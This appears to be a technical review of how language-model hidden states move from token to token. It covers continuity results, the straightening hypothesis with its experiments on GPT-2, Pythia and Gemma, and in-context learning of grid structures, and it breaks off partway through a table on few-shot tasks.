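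Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved a kind of continuity that applies directly to tokens. For any tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a fraction $\delta$ that depends on the model but not on the length of the text. If two texts of the same length end in the same token and differ in at most a fraction $\delta$ of their earlier tokens, the model's predicted probabilities for them differ by at most $\varepsilon$. The theorem holds for transformers with bounded position encodings, such as the rotary encoding of the Llama models.

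The test used a string of 190 zeros. Changing one randomly chosen digit other than the last never changed any model's predicted next token in 100 random versions. Changes near the end of the string had the most effect and early ones almost none. This is evidence that the models are insensitive to small edits when the last token stays the same, but most steps on a path don't meet that condition. When a model reads "The dog" and then "saw", the last token changes from "dog" to "saw".

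### Closeness needs a yardstick

Successive states are close only in comparison with something. A natural yardstick is the distance between two states $h$ and $h'$ picked at random from the same collection:

$$D = \frac{\mathbb E\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert h-h'\rVert^2}$$

The ratio $D$ compares how much neighbouring points differ with how much random pairs differ. For a stationary sequence, $D = 1-r_1$, where $r_1$ is the lag-one autocorrelation. $D$ is 1 for independent points and close to 0 when neighbours nearly coincide, and it can exceed 1 if neighbours differ more than random pairs do. The random lookup table fails this test of closeness between neighbours, so closeness is a better definition of smoothness than continuity of the network.

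Not every published measure of smoothness adjusts for scale. *Latent Trajectory Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "state continuity" as the mean distance between successive final-layer states and treats a small value as a sign of smooth dynamics. This is the average step length, so it is of little use for comparing models whose hidden states differ in scale.

$D$ also depends on which collection of states we use to measure the spread. In the earlier example of a context vector of length 10 plus independent noise of length 1, suppose that the context vectors of different texts point in unrelated directions. If we compare steps with the spread across many texts, $D$ is about 0.01 and the path looks very smooth. If we compare them with the spread within one text, $D$ is 1 and the path looks random. Both figures are correct, because each text stays in its own region but the order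 of its states within that region doesn't matter.

A massive activation on the first token can also make $D$ misleading. It affects only one step, whereas a spike mid-text affects two. If it is large enough to dominate both averages, $D$ falls to about one half even when all the other states are independent.

The limited evidence suggests that individual steps are not small. *Chaos in reason* (2026) tracks the distance between pairs of nearby trajectories in models that reason step by step. The distance fluctuates strongly from one token to the next when measured between single-token states, while embeddings of whole sentences give smoother curves. These fluctuations seem to be part of the path rather than measurement noise, as the paper describes them, because a model computes its states from the text without random error. The paper also gives a more convincing explanation, which is that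 a single token's hidden state mostly encodes information about that token and its surroundings, so it changes a great deal when the token changes.

### Distinct prefixes, nearly identical states

This is consistent with the theorem that each final state almost surely identifies its whole prefix, because the final states of two prefixes can be distinct even if they differ only slightly.

In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between two final states as a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw almost surely misses it. They rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prefixes, then show that ordinary training almost surely does not move the weights into the thin set.

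In their measurements of 100,000 prompts, the closest two states in Llama 3.1 8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 apart in the middle and 0.620 apart at the end. They counted two states as a collision only if the distance between them was below 0.000001. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states and appended every token in the vocabulary to each one, which gave 343 billion pairs per model. For a single prompt, this produces every point that the path could reach next. They found no collisions.

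The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), which extends the result from hidden states to predicted probabilities, mentions this limitation. A state of GPT-2 small stored as 768 sixteen-bit numbers can take at most $2^{12{,}288}$ values, but there are about $2^{15{,}992}$ possible texts of 1,024 tokens, the longest that the model accepts. Many of these texts must therefore share a final state. Almost all of the possible texts are gibberish, so a search through ordinary prompts would be very unlikely to find two with the same final state.

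In some simple texts, successive hidden states become almost identical. In *Transformers need glasses!*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) compared a long text with the same text plus one more copy of its last token. They proved that the two final states become arbitrarily close as the text gets longer, if the influence of position fades with distance. They also gave Gemma 7B a prompt that asked how many ones a sequence contained, followed by a row of ones. After about 50 ones, adding another changed the final state by little more than the rounding error. The effect appeared later when the digits varied, and in a similar copying task, a comma after every third digit kept the states apart.

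This happens because attention computes an average. Suppose ten other tokens come before the ones and every token gets equal weight. Going from 50 ones to 51 raises their share of the average from 83.3 to 83.6 percent. The last token is the same in both cases, so the model also computes nearly the same query.

Pasten and colleagues object that the assumption about position doesn't hold in standard models, and that the theorem covers only texts that differ by a repeated last token. Both points limit the theorem's scope, but the case it covers is a step on an across-token path, since the text with 50 ones is a prefix of the text with 51. In a long run of the same token, the steps shrink and the path almost stops. By the closeness test, this is the smoothest path a model could produce, but it is smooth because the hidden states barely distinguish one count from the next.

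### Giving tokens a duration

Marro and colleagues take the idea of continuous time literally. In their account, a text is a function $x(t)$ that holds the embedding of one token for a certain time and then switches to the next. The length of time is the token's duration. They replace the sum over positions in attention with an integral:

$$y(t) = \frac{1}{Z_t}\int_0^t \exp\!\left(\frac{q(t)\cdot k(s)}{\sqrt m}\right) v(s)\,ds$$

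Here $q$, $k$ and $v$ are the query, key and value, $m$ is the length of the key vector, and $Z_t$ makes the weights add up to one. Because the input is constant during each token, the integral turns back into a sum at the end of a token:

$$y_t = \frac{1}{Z_t}\sum_{j\le t} \delta_j\,\exp\!\left(\frac{q_t\cdot k_j}{\sqrt m}\right) v_j$$

The duration $\delta_j$ is the only new quantity, and setting every duration to 1 gives ordinary attention. If four tokens have equal scores and one of them has a duration of one half, its weight falls from 25 to 14 percent. The method needs no retraining. It takes the embeddings as input, adds the logarithm of each token's duration to its attention score, and allows fractional positions, so the token after one of duration 0.5 comes only half a position later.

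They then asked Llama 3 8B how many fruits appear in the sentence "apple apple apple apple". With normal durations, the model answered 4. As they shortened the four "apple" tokens, its most probable answer changed to 3, then 2, then 1.

They repeated this with 200 counting tasks and six models, leaving out cases in which the tokenizer split the repeated word. For each task, they counted how many different digits became the most probable answer at some duration. The average was 2.9, compared with one for a model whose answer didn't depend on duration.

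| Model | Different answers, relative to a constant answer | Counting only answers from 1 to the true number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 3.60 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.57 | 3.56 |
| Phi 3 Medium | 3.43 | 3.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.37 | 3.37 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 1.95 | 1.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| All models | 2.90 | 2.70 |

Four models went through most of the possible counts, while Gemma 1 and Mistral usually gave only one or two, a clear split that the averages don't show. The reported increase of 205 percent from shortening whole sentences in a list of events excludes answers outside the expected range, whereas the 190 percent figure includes them. Without those answers, the figure for repeated words is 170 percent.

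These results show that trained models handle fractional durations in an orderly way, although nothing in their training required it. The formula makes this less surprising, because four tokens with identical keys and values and a duration of one quarter each contribute exactly as much to the sum as one token of normal duration. Real "apple" tokens differ somewhat in position and context, but the formula still makes four short ones resemble one of normal duration. The positions also shrink along with the durations, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models count by attention weight or by the length of the quoted passage.

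Another of their experiments suggests that token boundaries still matter. When they shortened one of the numbers in an addition problem, five of the six models treated a two-digit number as if it had one digit in 92 to 100 percent of the problems, by their most lenient criterion. Llama 3, which stores a two-digit number as a single token, did so in only 29 percent.

Every token in ordinary text has a duration of 1, so the continuous-time model computes exactly the same hidden states as the original model. Infinitely many functions would fit the same data between tokens, and Marro and colleagues chose the simplest. Their $x(t)$ jumps at every token boundary, and the query and hidden state jump with it. A path can therefore have a value at every moment and still not be smooth. To be testable on ordinary text, a theory would have to specify how the state moves between tokens, for instance with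 a differential equation, and predict where it arrives.

### An added "not", a new topic and a closing bracket

"The door is now locked" and "The door is not locked" differ in one token but have opposite meanings. Continuity of the network allows any difference between their final states, because "now" and "not" have different embeddings. The theorem of Pasten and colleagues applies, since both sentences have the same length and the same last word, but one word in five is a large fraction. The theorem meaningfully constrains the model only if the sentence is part of a much longer text, and there the constraint is a drawback, because a single "not" should sometimes change the answer however long the text is.

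The distance between hidden states doesn't capture the effect of "not" either. A prediction may depend on only a few directions in the space, so a short step along one of them can reverse the answer, while a long step in other directions leaves it unchanged. The transition becomes smooth if each token has a duration that can vary continuously. As the duration of "not" in "The door is not locked" shrinks to zero, its attention weight vanishes, the later words move up to fill the gap, and the state at "locked" approaches its value in "The door is locked". In ordinary text, however, "not" is either present or absent, so the model never reads the intermediate cases.

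A change of topic is hard to detect for a different reason. If single-token states mostly reflect the current word, the step into a new topic may be no longer than the steps on either side of it. The change would appear only when we compare states many tokens apart, on opposite sides of the boundary. The ratio $D$ uses only neighbouring states, so it could miss the change. In the continuous-time model, the input jumps at every token, not only at the boundary.

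A predictable token need not make a small step. In code, for example, a closing bracket is often almost certain to come next, but it has a different embedding from the token before it, and it changes what may follow because it ends the list of arguments. Similarly, *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) finds that easily predicted words in prose, such as "and" and "that", can turn the path away from its previous direction, probably because they open a new part of the sentence.

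Code also shows that smoothness isn't always desirable. One wrong token can stop a program from running, so a model that checks syntax should react sharply to it. Pasten and colleagues gave several models correct and incorrect versions of 100 Python functions and asked whether the code would compile. Each incorrect version had a single-token error, such as "for" in place of an equals sign. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 responded to the error in 21 percent of the pairs. Phi-4, a model trained largely on code, gave the same answer to both versions every time.

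## Whether models straighten the path in order to predict

In a trained language model, the across-token path usually turns less sharply in the middle layers than in the first one. The straightening hypothesis explains this as a result of learning to predict. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The next point of a straight path is easy to extrapolate from the points before it.
2. Training on next-token prediction rewards hidden states that make the following state predictable.
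3. Training therefore makes the path straighter.

Experiments support the conclusion fairly well, though the straightening is modest. The premises have weaker support, and if they are false, paths may straighten for reasons largely unrelated to extrapolation.

### The idea came from vision research

A video frame is a point whose coordinates are the brightness values of its pixels, so a video is a path, and we can compute its turning angles with the same formula. Natural videos follow crooked paths in pixel space that are hard to extrapolate. Neuroscientists proposed that the visual system straightens these paths, which would help an animal predict what it will see next.

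Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, tested this in anaesthetised macaques. They recorded neurons in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, while showing single video frames in random order, then put the responses back into the order of the video. For natural videos, the neural path turned less than the pixel path by a median of 9.9 degrees, after a correction for bias in the estimates. They also made artificial videos that fade from the first frame to the last. These are straight in pixels, but the neural path turned more, by a median of 24.4 degrees. The neurons straightened only the kind of sequence that occurs in nature, as the hypothesis predicts. However, the neural path was significantly straighter in only 23 of the 127 recordings for natural videos when each was tested individually.

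The straightening seems to build up from one stage of visual processing to the next. In *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, Nguyen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured a median reduction in curvature of 2.7 degrees in V1 and 10.5 degrees in V2, the next area. Their estimates of the reduction from human perception were between 40 and 59 degrees.

The macaques in these experiments saw the frames in random order, so their neurons could not use the preceding frames of the video, and the straightening came from how they responded to each frame separately. A transformer's hidden state, however, depends on the whole prefix, so its path could become straighter merely because neighbouring states share most of their context.

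The angles are also very different. In the recording that Hénaff and colleagues use as their main example, the mean angle was 83 degrees in pixels and 19 degrees in the neurons. If all steps are the same length, predicting that the last step will repeat gives a squared error of about 1.8 at 83 degrees and 0.1 at 19 degrees. Predicting no movement gives an error of 1, so extrapolation would help greatly for the neurons but make predictions worse for the pixels. This recording was an unusually strong case, but no published average for ordinary sentences in a language model is close to 19 degrees.

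Training on prediction may be one way to straighten paths, but work on vision networks suggests it is not the only one. AlexNet, a network trained to classify images, did not straighten natural videos, which suggested that a predictive objective might be necessary. But Toosi and Issa (2022), in *Representational straightening of natural movies in robust feedforward neural networks*, reported straightening in image networks that were robust to small changes in their input.

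### Four experiments on GPT-2

Hosseini and Fedorenko applied the hypothesis to language. Their main experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1,600 dimensions, and 8,408 sentences of 6 to 19 words from books, newspapers and websites. The mean turning angle was about 120 degrees at the input and had fallen roughly 10 degrees by the middle layers. After that it stayed level for some sentences and rose for others. Hosseini and Fedorenko suggest that it rises because the model has to convert its states back into words.

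As a control, they tested an untrained copy of the model, with random weights. It showed no systematic change from layer to layer, so the architecture alone doesn't straighten the path. They also generated 8,408 random paths of matching lengths, which had a mean angle of 119.99 degrees. By this measure, the trained model's path starts out indistinguishable from a series of independent points and becomes slightly straighter.

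In the second experiment, the fall in angle grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters across five GPT-2 models, which ranged from 82 million to 1.56 billion parameters. Hosseini and Fedorenko also trained four copies of a 12-layer model on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens. There was almost no straightening at 1 million tokens, more at 10 million and more again at 100 million, but no more at 1 billion than at 100 million.

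They suggest that larger and better-trained models predict better because they straighten their trajectories more. That is possible, but larger models also have more layers (6 in the smallest and 48 in the largest) and differ in many other ways. The plateau also depends on measuring straightening from the first layer, since the absolute angle kept falling with more data. The absolute angles fit the hypothesis better, but some of the improvement in them is already present in the first layer.

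The third experiment compared human text with the model's own. Hosseini and Fedorenko gave GPT-2 XL the first three tokens of each of 5,815 sentences and had it generate seven more, always choosing the most probable token. For example, the model continued "He is a" with "very good player, he is a", while the human sentence continued with "young pup and will learn over". The model's continuations had straighter paths than the human sentences from about layer 7 on, and the difference was greatest around layer 20. The result also held for longer continuations and for less repetitive ways of choosing tokens.

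If a model predicts by extending a straight line, the tokens it prefers should keep the path straight. Hosseini and Fedorenko call this perhaps the most direct test of the hypothesis. However, a model that always picks its most probable token also produces unusually predictable text, so anything that makes the path straighter for predictable text would give the same result, whether or not the model extrapolates.

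The fourth experiment directly measured how the straightness of a sentence's path relates to its predictability. It averaged the surprisal of each sentence's words, estimated from counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of text. In the trained model, sentences with higher surprisal had more crooked paths. The correlation was strongest around layer 20, but it was no more than about 0.2, so surprisal explains at most about 4 percent of the variation between sentences. A measure of surprisal based on grammar gave a similar pattern, and word frequency gave a weaker one, so rare words don't fully explain the effect.

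### The same pattern in other models

The basic finding has replicated well. Hosseini and Fedorenko found the same fall in angle in two other transformer families, Pythia and OPT, and in RWKV, a recurrent network. Hosseini and colleagues later found that straightening also peaks in the middle layers of Gemma 2.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) uses the mean turning angle as one of seven measures of how well each layer represents a text. In Pythia models from 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the angle was smaller in larger models. Over the training of one Pythia model, it fell mainly in the middle layers, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase. The angle varied less from layer to layer in Mamba, a model that carries a state of fixed size.

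They also found that layers with lower angles tended to do better on 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. This is limited evidence that models straighten the path in order to predict. The comparison is between layers of one model, and many properties of a model peak or dip in the middle layers, so any two of them will tend to correlate. The tasks also have little to do with next-token prediction. The final layer, which produces the prediction, usually did worse on them than a middle layer.

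BERT is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. It learns to fill in missing words using the text on both sides, so it has no particular reason to make the next state predictable from the previous ones. Yet Hosseini and Fedorenko found that BERT-large also straightens sentences in its later layers, where its angles correlate with surprisal. Skean and colleagues found smaller changes between layers in BERT-base. BERT's straightening counts against the idea that straight paths serve specifically to extrapolate forwards, but it doesn't refute a broader version of the hypothesis, because filling in a missing word is still a kind of prediction.

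### Sharper turns and less certain predictions

A correlation across whole sentences does not show whether the angle matters at the point where the model predicts. To test this in GPT-2 XL and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, King and colleagues compared the mean of the last three turning angles with next-token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

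In both models, entropy tended to be higher when recent turns were sharper. The correlation peaked near 0.15, around the layers where paths are straightest (about layer 23 of 48 in GPT-2 XL), which accounts for only about 2 percent of the variation in entropy. King and colleagues reasonably point out that one angle is a very crude summary of a state with thousands of dimensions. Even so, in the straightest layers the angle correlated with entropy more strongly than the length of the state vectors or the distance between them did.

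King and colleagues measured six of the many copies of Pythia that its developers saved during training. At first the angles were large in every layer and correlated only weakly with entropy. After about 0.7 percent of training, the angles in the early and middle layers had fallen considerably and the correlation had risen sharply. The two changes may have a common cause, since a model learns a great deal else at this stage, but their timing fits the hypothesis.

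Factors other than predictability also influence the path. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* reports that paths are also straighter at the ends of sentences, and that whether a boundary is present explains much less of the variation in surprisal than in the geometry of the states.

### Changing the angle by moving one state

To find out whether the angle affects entropy, King and colleagues changed it. They took the hidden state at one token in a middle layer, moved it by 20 percent of the length of the step to the next token, and let the rest of the model run from the new state. They did this 300 times for each token and checked whether the moves that sharpened the turn also raised the entropy. The five versions of the experiment differed in the directions they allowed:

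| Directions allowed | Effect of angle on entropy |
|---|---|
| Any direction in the whole space | No reliable link |
| A random low-dimensional subspace | No reliable link |
| The main directions in which all states vary | No reliable link |
| The main directions of this text's own steps | Positive link |
| The plane of the last two steps | Strongest positive link |

King and colleagues conclude that the model is sensitive to curvature along its path and robust to curvature changes in other directions. The positive results are good evidence that something about this plane matters, but the negative results are less informative because of how the turning angle works.

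The angle between two steps changes almost entirely through movement within the plane that contains them. In GPT-2 XL, whose hidden states have 1,600 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to this plane. If the steps are equal in length and the last turn is 110 degrees, a typical random move of the size King and colleagues used changes that turn by less than one degree, while a move of the same size within the plane can change it by more than 11 degrees. A random move therefore mostly changes other features of the state, which may also affect the entropy, and those effects will hide any effect of the angle. King and colleagues reweighted their samples to compare angle changes of similar size, but this doesn't remove the other changes. We would expect almost no correlation for random moves even if the angle did affect the entropy.

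The positive result also has another possible explanation. Suppose that the state moves within the plane and the last step keeps its length. Sharpening the turn then brings $h_t$ closer to $h_{t-2}$, the state two tokens earlier. With steps of length 1, the distance between the two is

$$\lVert h_t-h_{t-2}\rVert = 2\cos\frac{\theta}{2}$$

This is 1.15 for a turn of 110 degrees and 1.00 for a turn of 120. So making the path more crooked also makes the current state more similar to an old one. The old state was used to predict a token that the model has already read, so mixing some of it back in could easily make the new prediction less certain, even if the model doesn't extrapolate at all.

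The effect also depends on depth. It was negligible in early layers and reversed in the late layers of Pythia, where sharper turns went with lower entropy. King and colleagues treat the late-layer result as general disruption, because moves along the path in those layers badly scrambled the model's ranking of possible next tokens, whereas moves in the middle layers mostly preserved it. This is a fair reason to focus on the middle layers, but it limits the causal evidence to one part of the network.

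### Training for straighter or more crooked paths

In their last experiment, King and colleagues trained three groups of small 12-layer models on 100 million tokens. For one group, they added a term to the loss that penalized large turning angles in layers 7 and 8. For another, the added term rewarded large turning angles in those layers. They trained the third group normally. Each group had three models with different random starting weights.

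As intended, the penalty made the paths straighter or more crooked in the middle layers. Models with straighter paths had slightly lower entropy on all three test datasets, and those with more crooked paths had higher entropy on two of them. King and colleagues measured entropy only on sentences where the angle had moved in the intended direction in both groups, so the effect on all text may be smaller.

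The straightening hypothesis is about prediction, however, and the three groups had similar loss on unseen text. If straight paths were important for predicting the next token, we would expect the crooked models to do worse. But the penalty was weak. Its maximum weight was 0.01, so if the angles were in radians, a fall of 10 degrees would reduce the loss by less than 0.002 per layer. A stronger penalty might have made prediction worse, and penalties at other layers did raise the loss. A related loss that favours locally straight paths has reportedly made training more data-efficient.

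It is also unclear whether lower entropy is an improvement. A well-calibrated model's average entropy equals its average surprisal, which is the loss. Lowering entropy without changing the loss would therefore help if the original model was underconfident, but otherwise it would do harm. King and colleagues leave open whether the straighter models are better calibrated.

### The angles are too wide for simple extrapolation

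The first premise is true of straight paths, but the average angles in GPT-2 XL stay above 100 degrees in every layer. Repeating the last step would be a better prediction than no movement only if the angle were below 60 degrees.

Using a longer history of states doesn't clearly support the idea either. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* fits a straight line to the three preceding states in a middle layer of GPT-2 and measures how far the next state lands from it. If the model predicted words by extending such a line, words whose states land far from it should usually be surprising. The correlation between this distance and surprisal was only 0.044.

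The hypothesis could still hold if the model extrapolates only the part of each state that follows a fairly straight path. *Priors in Time* (2025) offers some support for this. It separates each state into a part that can be predicted from the context and a part that is new, and finds that the predictable part follows smooth paths. King and colleagues also acknowledge that the angle misses other things that affect predictability, such as whether nearby paths converge.

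The hypothesis may be right about some directions even though it is wrong about the full hidden state. But this is a different claim from the original, and a mean angle over all directions can't establish it. Someone would have to identify in advance which part of the hidden state follows a straight path, then show that the model uses the direction of that path to predict.

### Next-token training does not ask for predictable states

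The second premise has a simpler problem. The model has to predict the next token, not the next state $h_{t+1}$, so training does not directly penalise an unexpected $h_{t+1}$.

The model also can't predict $h_{t+1}$ exactly, because that state depends on a token it hasn't read yet. Suppose two next tokens are equally likely and would lead to states $A$ and $B$. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is the midpoint of $A$ and $B$, even though the next state will be one or the other. Extending a straight line can at best find this average. The model needs the probabilities of both tokens. It can compute them without knowing the average state, and knowing the average state may not be enough to compute them.

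Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, make a related argument. They say that ordinary training gives a transformer no inherent reason to compress the past into a compact state with consistent rules of change, because attention can look up earlier tokens whenever the model needs them. To supply that reason, they add a second task. A small network receives the current final-layer state and the next token, and must predict the next state:

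$$\hat h_{t+1} = p_\psi(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

Here $x_{t+1}$ is the next token and $p_\psi$ is the small network. They prove that if a model performs both tasks perfectly, its state contains everything in the prefix that is relevant to predicting later tokens. In their experiments, the extra task made the states more compact and improved results in planning and language modelling.

Ordinary training may still make states more predictable indirectly, since the keys and values at one position have to be useful at later ones. But if it already rewarded predictable states strongly, an explicit reward should have added little. The method also shows that states can be predictable without lying on a straight path, because the small network can learn a different movement for every token. A path that turns sharply at each token can still follow a consistent rule.

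### Slowly changing context could have the same effect

Hosseini and Fedorenko also offer a rival explanation. Predicting language may benefit from slowly changing information, such as the topic or the structure of the current sentence. If a model carries this information from token to token, its states would change more gradually, and its path might become somewhat straighter as a side effect.

A simple calculation shows that this could account for the angles they found. If each state keeps a fixed fraction of the previous state's deviation from the average, and the rest is new and random, the autocorrelation is multiplied by that fraction with each token. By the formula given earlier, a fraction of 0.32 produces an angle of 110 degrees, so a model that carried over about a third of each state's deviation to the next token would show roughly as much straightening as GPT-2 XL. In such a process,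 once we know the current state, the direction of the last step doesn't help predict the next one.

The same 110 degrees could also come from a perfectly straight drift with a lot of noise. By the formula for a noisy drift, the drift per token would have to be about half the typical length of the noise. Extrapolation could then work if the model could separate the drift from the noise. We can't tell from the mean angle which of these two paths the model follows. An average below 90 degrees would be more informative, because the process with a fixed positive fraction can't produce one.

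Hosseini and Fedorenko also disabled parts of GPT-2 XL to see what the straightening depends on. Disabling attention in the early layers had the largest effect, making the path more crooked. This fits the slow-context explanation, since attention brings context into the state. It also fits extrapolation, because without attention no layer could relate one token to another.

The strongest argument for the straightening hypothesis is that straightness is linked to prediction in several ways. It increases with model size and training, it is greater for predictable text, and changing it along the path changes the model's certainty. The slow-context explanation can account for most of this, because larger and better-trained models make more use of context, and text is usually more predictable when its context is informative. The effect of changing the straightness is harder to explain this way.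 It gives some reason to think that the arrangement of recent states affects the prediction, even if the model isn't extending a line.

Hosseini and Fedorenko propose training models on artificial sequences and varying how far back the useful context reaches, which could separate the two explanations. If paths become straighter even when only the last few tokens matter, prediction itself is probably the cause, but if they become straighter only when the useful context is long, the cause is more likely to be slowly changing information. King and colleagues trained their models on books and Wikipedia, where useful context can be short or long, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

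## When more context makes the path straighter and when it does not

A language model can pick up a pattern from the text it is reading without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. If models straighten the across-token path in order to predict, the path should become straighter as the model picks up the pattern. Hosseini and colleagues tested this in Gemma 2 27B, which has 46 layers, using stories, random walks, question-and-answer examples and riddles. More context straightened the path in the random walks. In the question-and-answer examples and riddles, it straightened the path in some parts of the text but not in the answers.

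### Stories and random walks

The stories were 600 passages from LAMBADA, a collection in which people can guess the last word of a passage only if they have read all of it. Straightening grew through the early layers, peaked in layers 15 to 25 and declined towards the end. It shrank when Hosseini and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each passage, so it depends on word order and not only on which words occur. Shuffling breaks up short phrases as well as the story, so this comparison doesn't show how much distant context matters.

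The random walks allow a more controlled test. Hosseini and colleagues placed 36 common words, such as "apple", "bird" and "milk", at random on a 6 by 6 grid. Each step of a walk moves to a random neighbouring word, and the model reads only the resulting list of up to 1,024 words. The researchers measured the path over five-word test walks, placed within either the first 64 tokens (short context) or the last 64 (long context). The context never contained the test walk or any four-word piece of it.

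With a short context, the model gave similar scores to a word's neighbours and to other words on the grid. With a long context, it clearly favoured the neighbours (t = 122), and the path in layers 15 to 25 was straighter by 0.75 standard deviations (t = 7.46). The t statistic measures a difference relative to its uncertainty, while d, the number of standard deviations, measures it relative to the spread between individual walks. The participation ratio fell (d = 1.37) and elongation rose (d = 0.93), as we would expect if neighbouring states had become more alike.

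Across five context lengths from 64 to 1,024 tokens, average straightening correlated at 0.99 with the neighbours' scores and at 0.87 with the gap between neighbours and other words. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each is computed from only five averages and any two quantities that grow steadily with context will correlate highly. With five points, 0.87 is just short of significant at the usual 5 percent level.

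To check for copying, Hosseini and colleagues also put the test walk once near the start of a long context. This hardly changed the neighbours' scores (d = 0.10) or the straightening (t = 0.07). They take this as evidence that the model consults a learned representation of the grid rather than relying only on copying. But the grid has 60 links, which a walk can cross in either direction, so a walk of 1,000 steps already makes each of the 120 possible moves about eight times, and one more copy of the test walk adds very little. The control shows that the model doesn't need to have seen the whole test walk before, but it could still be recalling pairs of words.

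### Words that rearrange into a grid

The random-walk task comes from earlier work on how words' average hidden states are arranged, rather than on the path from token to token. In *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 8B random walks over 16 words on a 4 by 4 grid. For each word, they averaged the hidden states from its recent occurrences, then plotted the averages along their two main directions of variation. As the context grew, the 16 points came to form a recognisable grid. The distances between neighbouring words shrank to their minimum shortly before the model became good at naming valid next words.

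The arrangement somewhat affects the model's predictions. Park and colleagues took the state at the last word and moved it along only two main directions to the average position of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that word 57 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent without the move. Using three directions raised this to 68 percent. The researchers call the test rudimentary and the explanation incomplete.

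Averaging removes the reading order, so the grid is not itself an across-token trajectory, but we can calculate how a path over it would turn. A plain random walk on the 6 by 6 grid returns to the word it just left 30 percent of the time, continues in the same direction 22 percent of the time and otherwise turns a corner. If the 36 words had unrelated, equally distant vectors, returns would be 180-degree turns and all other moves 120-degree turns, for a mean of 138 degrees. If the words lay on a perfect flat grid, the mean would be 97 degrees. Learning the grid could therefore straighten the path considerably.

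This straightening would not help a model that predicts by extrapolating. In a random walk, the next word depends only on the current one, so the direction of the last step adds no information about it. The grid task was meant to extend the straightening hypothesis, but in this task straighter paths accompany better predictions even though extrapolation is a poor way to predict.

The grid arrangement probably isn't the whole explanation either. Hosseini and colleagues reproduced it in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 27B, where it was clearest in layer 44, but straightening in the base model peaks about 20 layers earlier.

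### Recalling pairs or learning a map

A model could solve the grid task without learning the grid. ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* proposes that Llama does this with two kinds of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within an attention layer. Some heads copy information from the previous token. Others, called induction heads, find earlier occurrences of the current word and retrieve the word that followed. Successive words in a walk are always neighbours on the grid, so the retrieved word is always a valid next move.

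Switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut accuracy from about 90 to 30 percent and destroyed the grid picture. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy to about 40 percent but left the grid intact. Switching off 32 random heads had little effect. The grid also appeared when the ICLR Blogposts analysis added to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors. The grid may therefore be a by-product of mixing each word with the one before it.

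The same mixing would straighten the across-token path, even without any prediction. Suppose each state is the current word's vector plus half of the previous word's, and the words are unrelated. The lag-one autocorrelation is then 0.4 and the lag-two autocorrelation is zero, so by the formula given earlier, the turning angle falls from 120 to about 100 degrees. However, previous-token heads work from the start of a text, so this can't by itself explain why straightening grows with context. The grid picture raises the same difficulty. Yang, Tanaka and Hu (2025) offer a possible solution in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations*. In their simplified transformer, the states of each word settle into a tight cluster as the context grows, and repeated averaging over layers draws neighbouring clusters together.

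The result of a second experiment by Hosseini and colleagues is harder to explain by the model recalling pairs. The walk moved among 16 hidden locations on a 4 by 4 grid, and each location had four words of similar meaning, such as four animals or four foods. At every step the model saw one of the current location's four words, chosen at random. A long context, now up to 2,048 tokens, again straightened the path (t = 11.62, d = 1.16).

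They also withheld some pairs of words from neighbouring locations until the test walks. The model still favoured the correct neighbours far more than it did with a short context (t = 31.1), though less than when it had seen the pairs (d = 0.78). The path was also straighter than with a short context (t = 6.0, d = 0.6). Exact recall of pairs can't produce this result, but looser recall might. If foods have often followed animals, a model that treats similar words alike can predict a food after "bird" without representing the grid's layout.

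Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Belief or Circuitry?* that recall and inferred structure work side by side. They gave Llama 3.1 8B two texts, one recording a walk on a grid and the other a walk on a ring, then replaced the state at the last word of one text with the corresponding state from the other. The predictions shifted towards the structure the new state came from, even for moves absent from the text that received it. This is weaker evidence of inference than it appears, because the text that supplied the state could have contained those moves, and the effect on them was strongest in layer 30 of 32, where the last state is close to a finished prediction.

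A model may not be able to use a grid that appears clearly in its hidden states. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found such grids in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. The models named valid next words when they continued a walk directly, but struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply. When they had to infer a rule such as "move two places down" from examples, they were about 40 percent accurate on a 4 by 4 grid. Some exceeded 75 percent when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle.

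### Templates straighten, answers do not

In the few-shot tasks, the model reads solved examples and then answers a new question of the same kind. An example might be "Q: Latvia" followed on the next line by "A: Riga". Hosseini and colleagues used eight examples per prompt and divided each example into the question, the fixed template (a line break and "A:") and the answer. They analysed only prompts in which the model answered the final question correctly.

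For the riddles, which had five options each, the comparison was between those with no examples before them and those with eight. The table gives t without its sign. F is a similar statistic for comparing more than two groups.

| Task and part | Effect of more examples on straightening | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals: question | Falls sharply after the first example, then levels off | t = 14.96, d = 2.18 |
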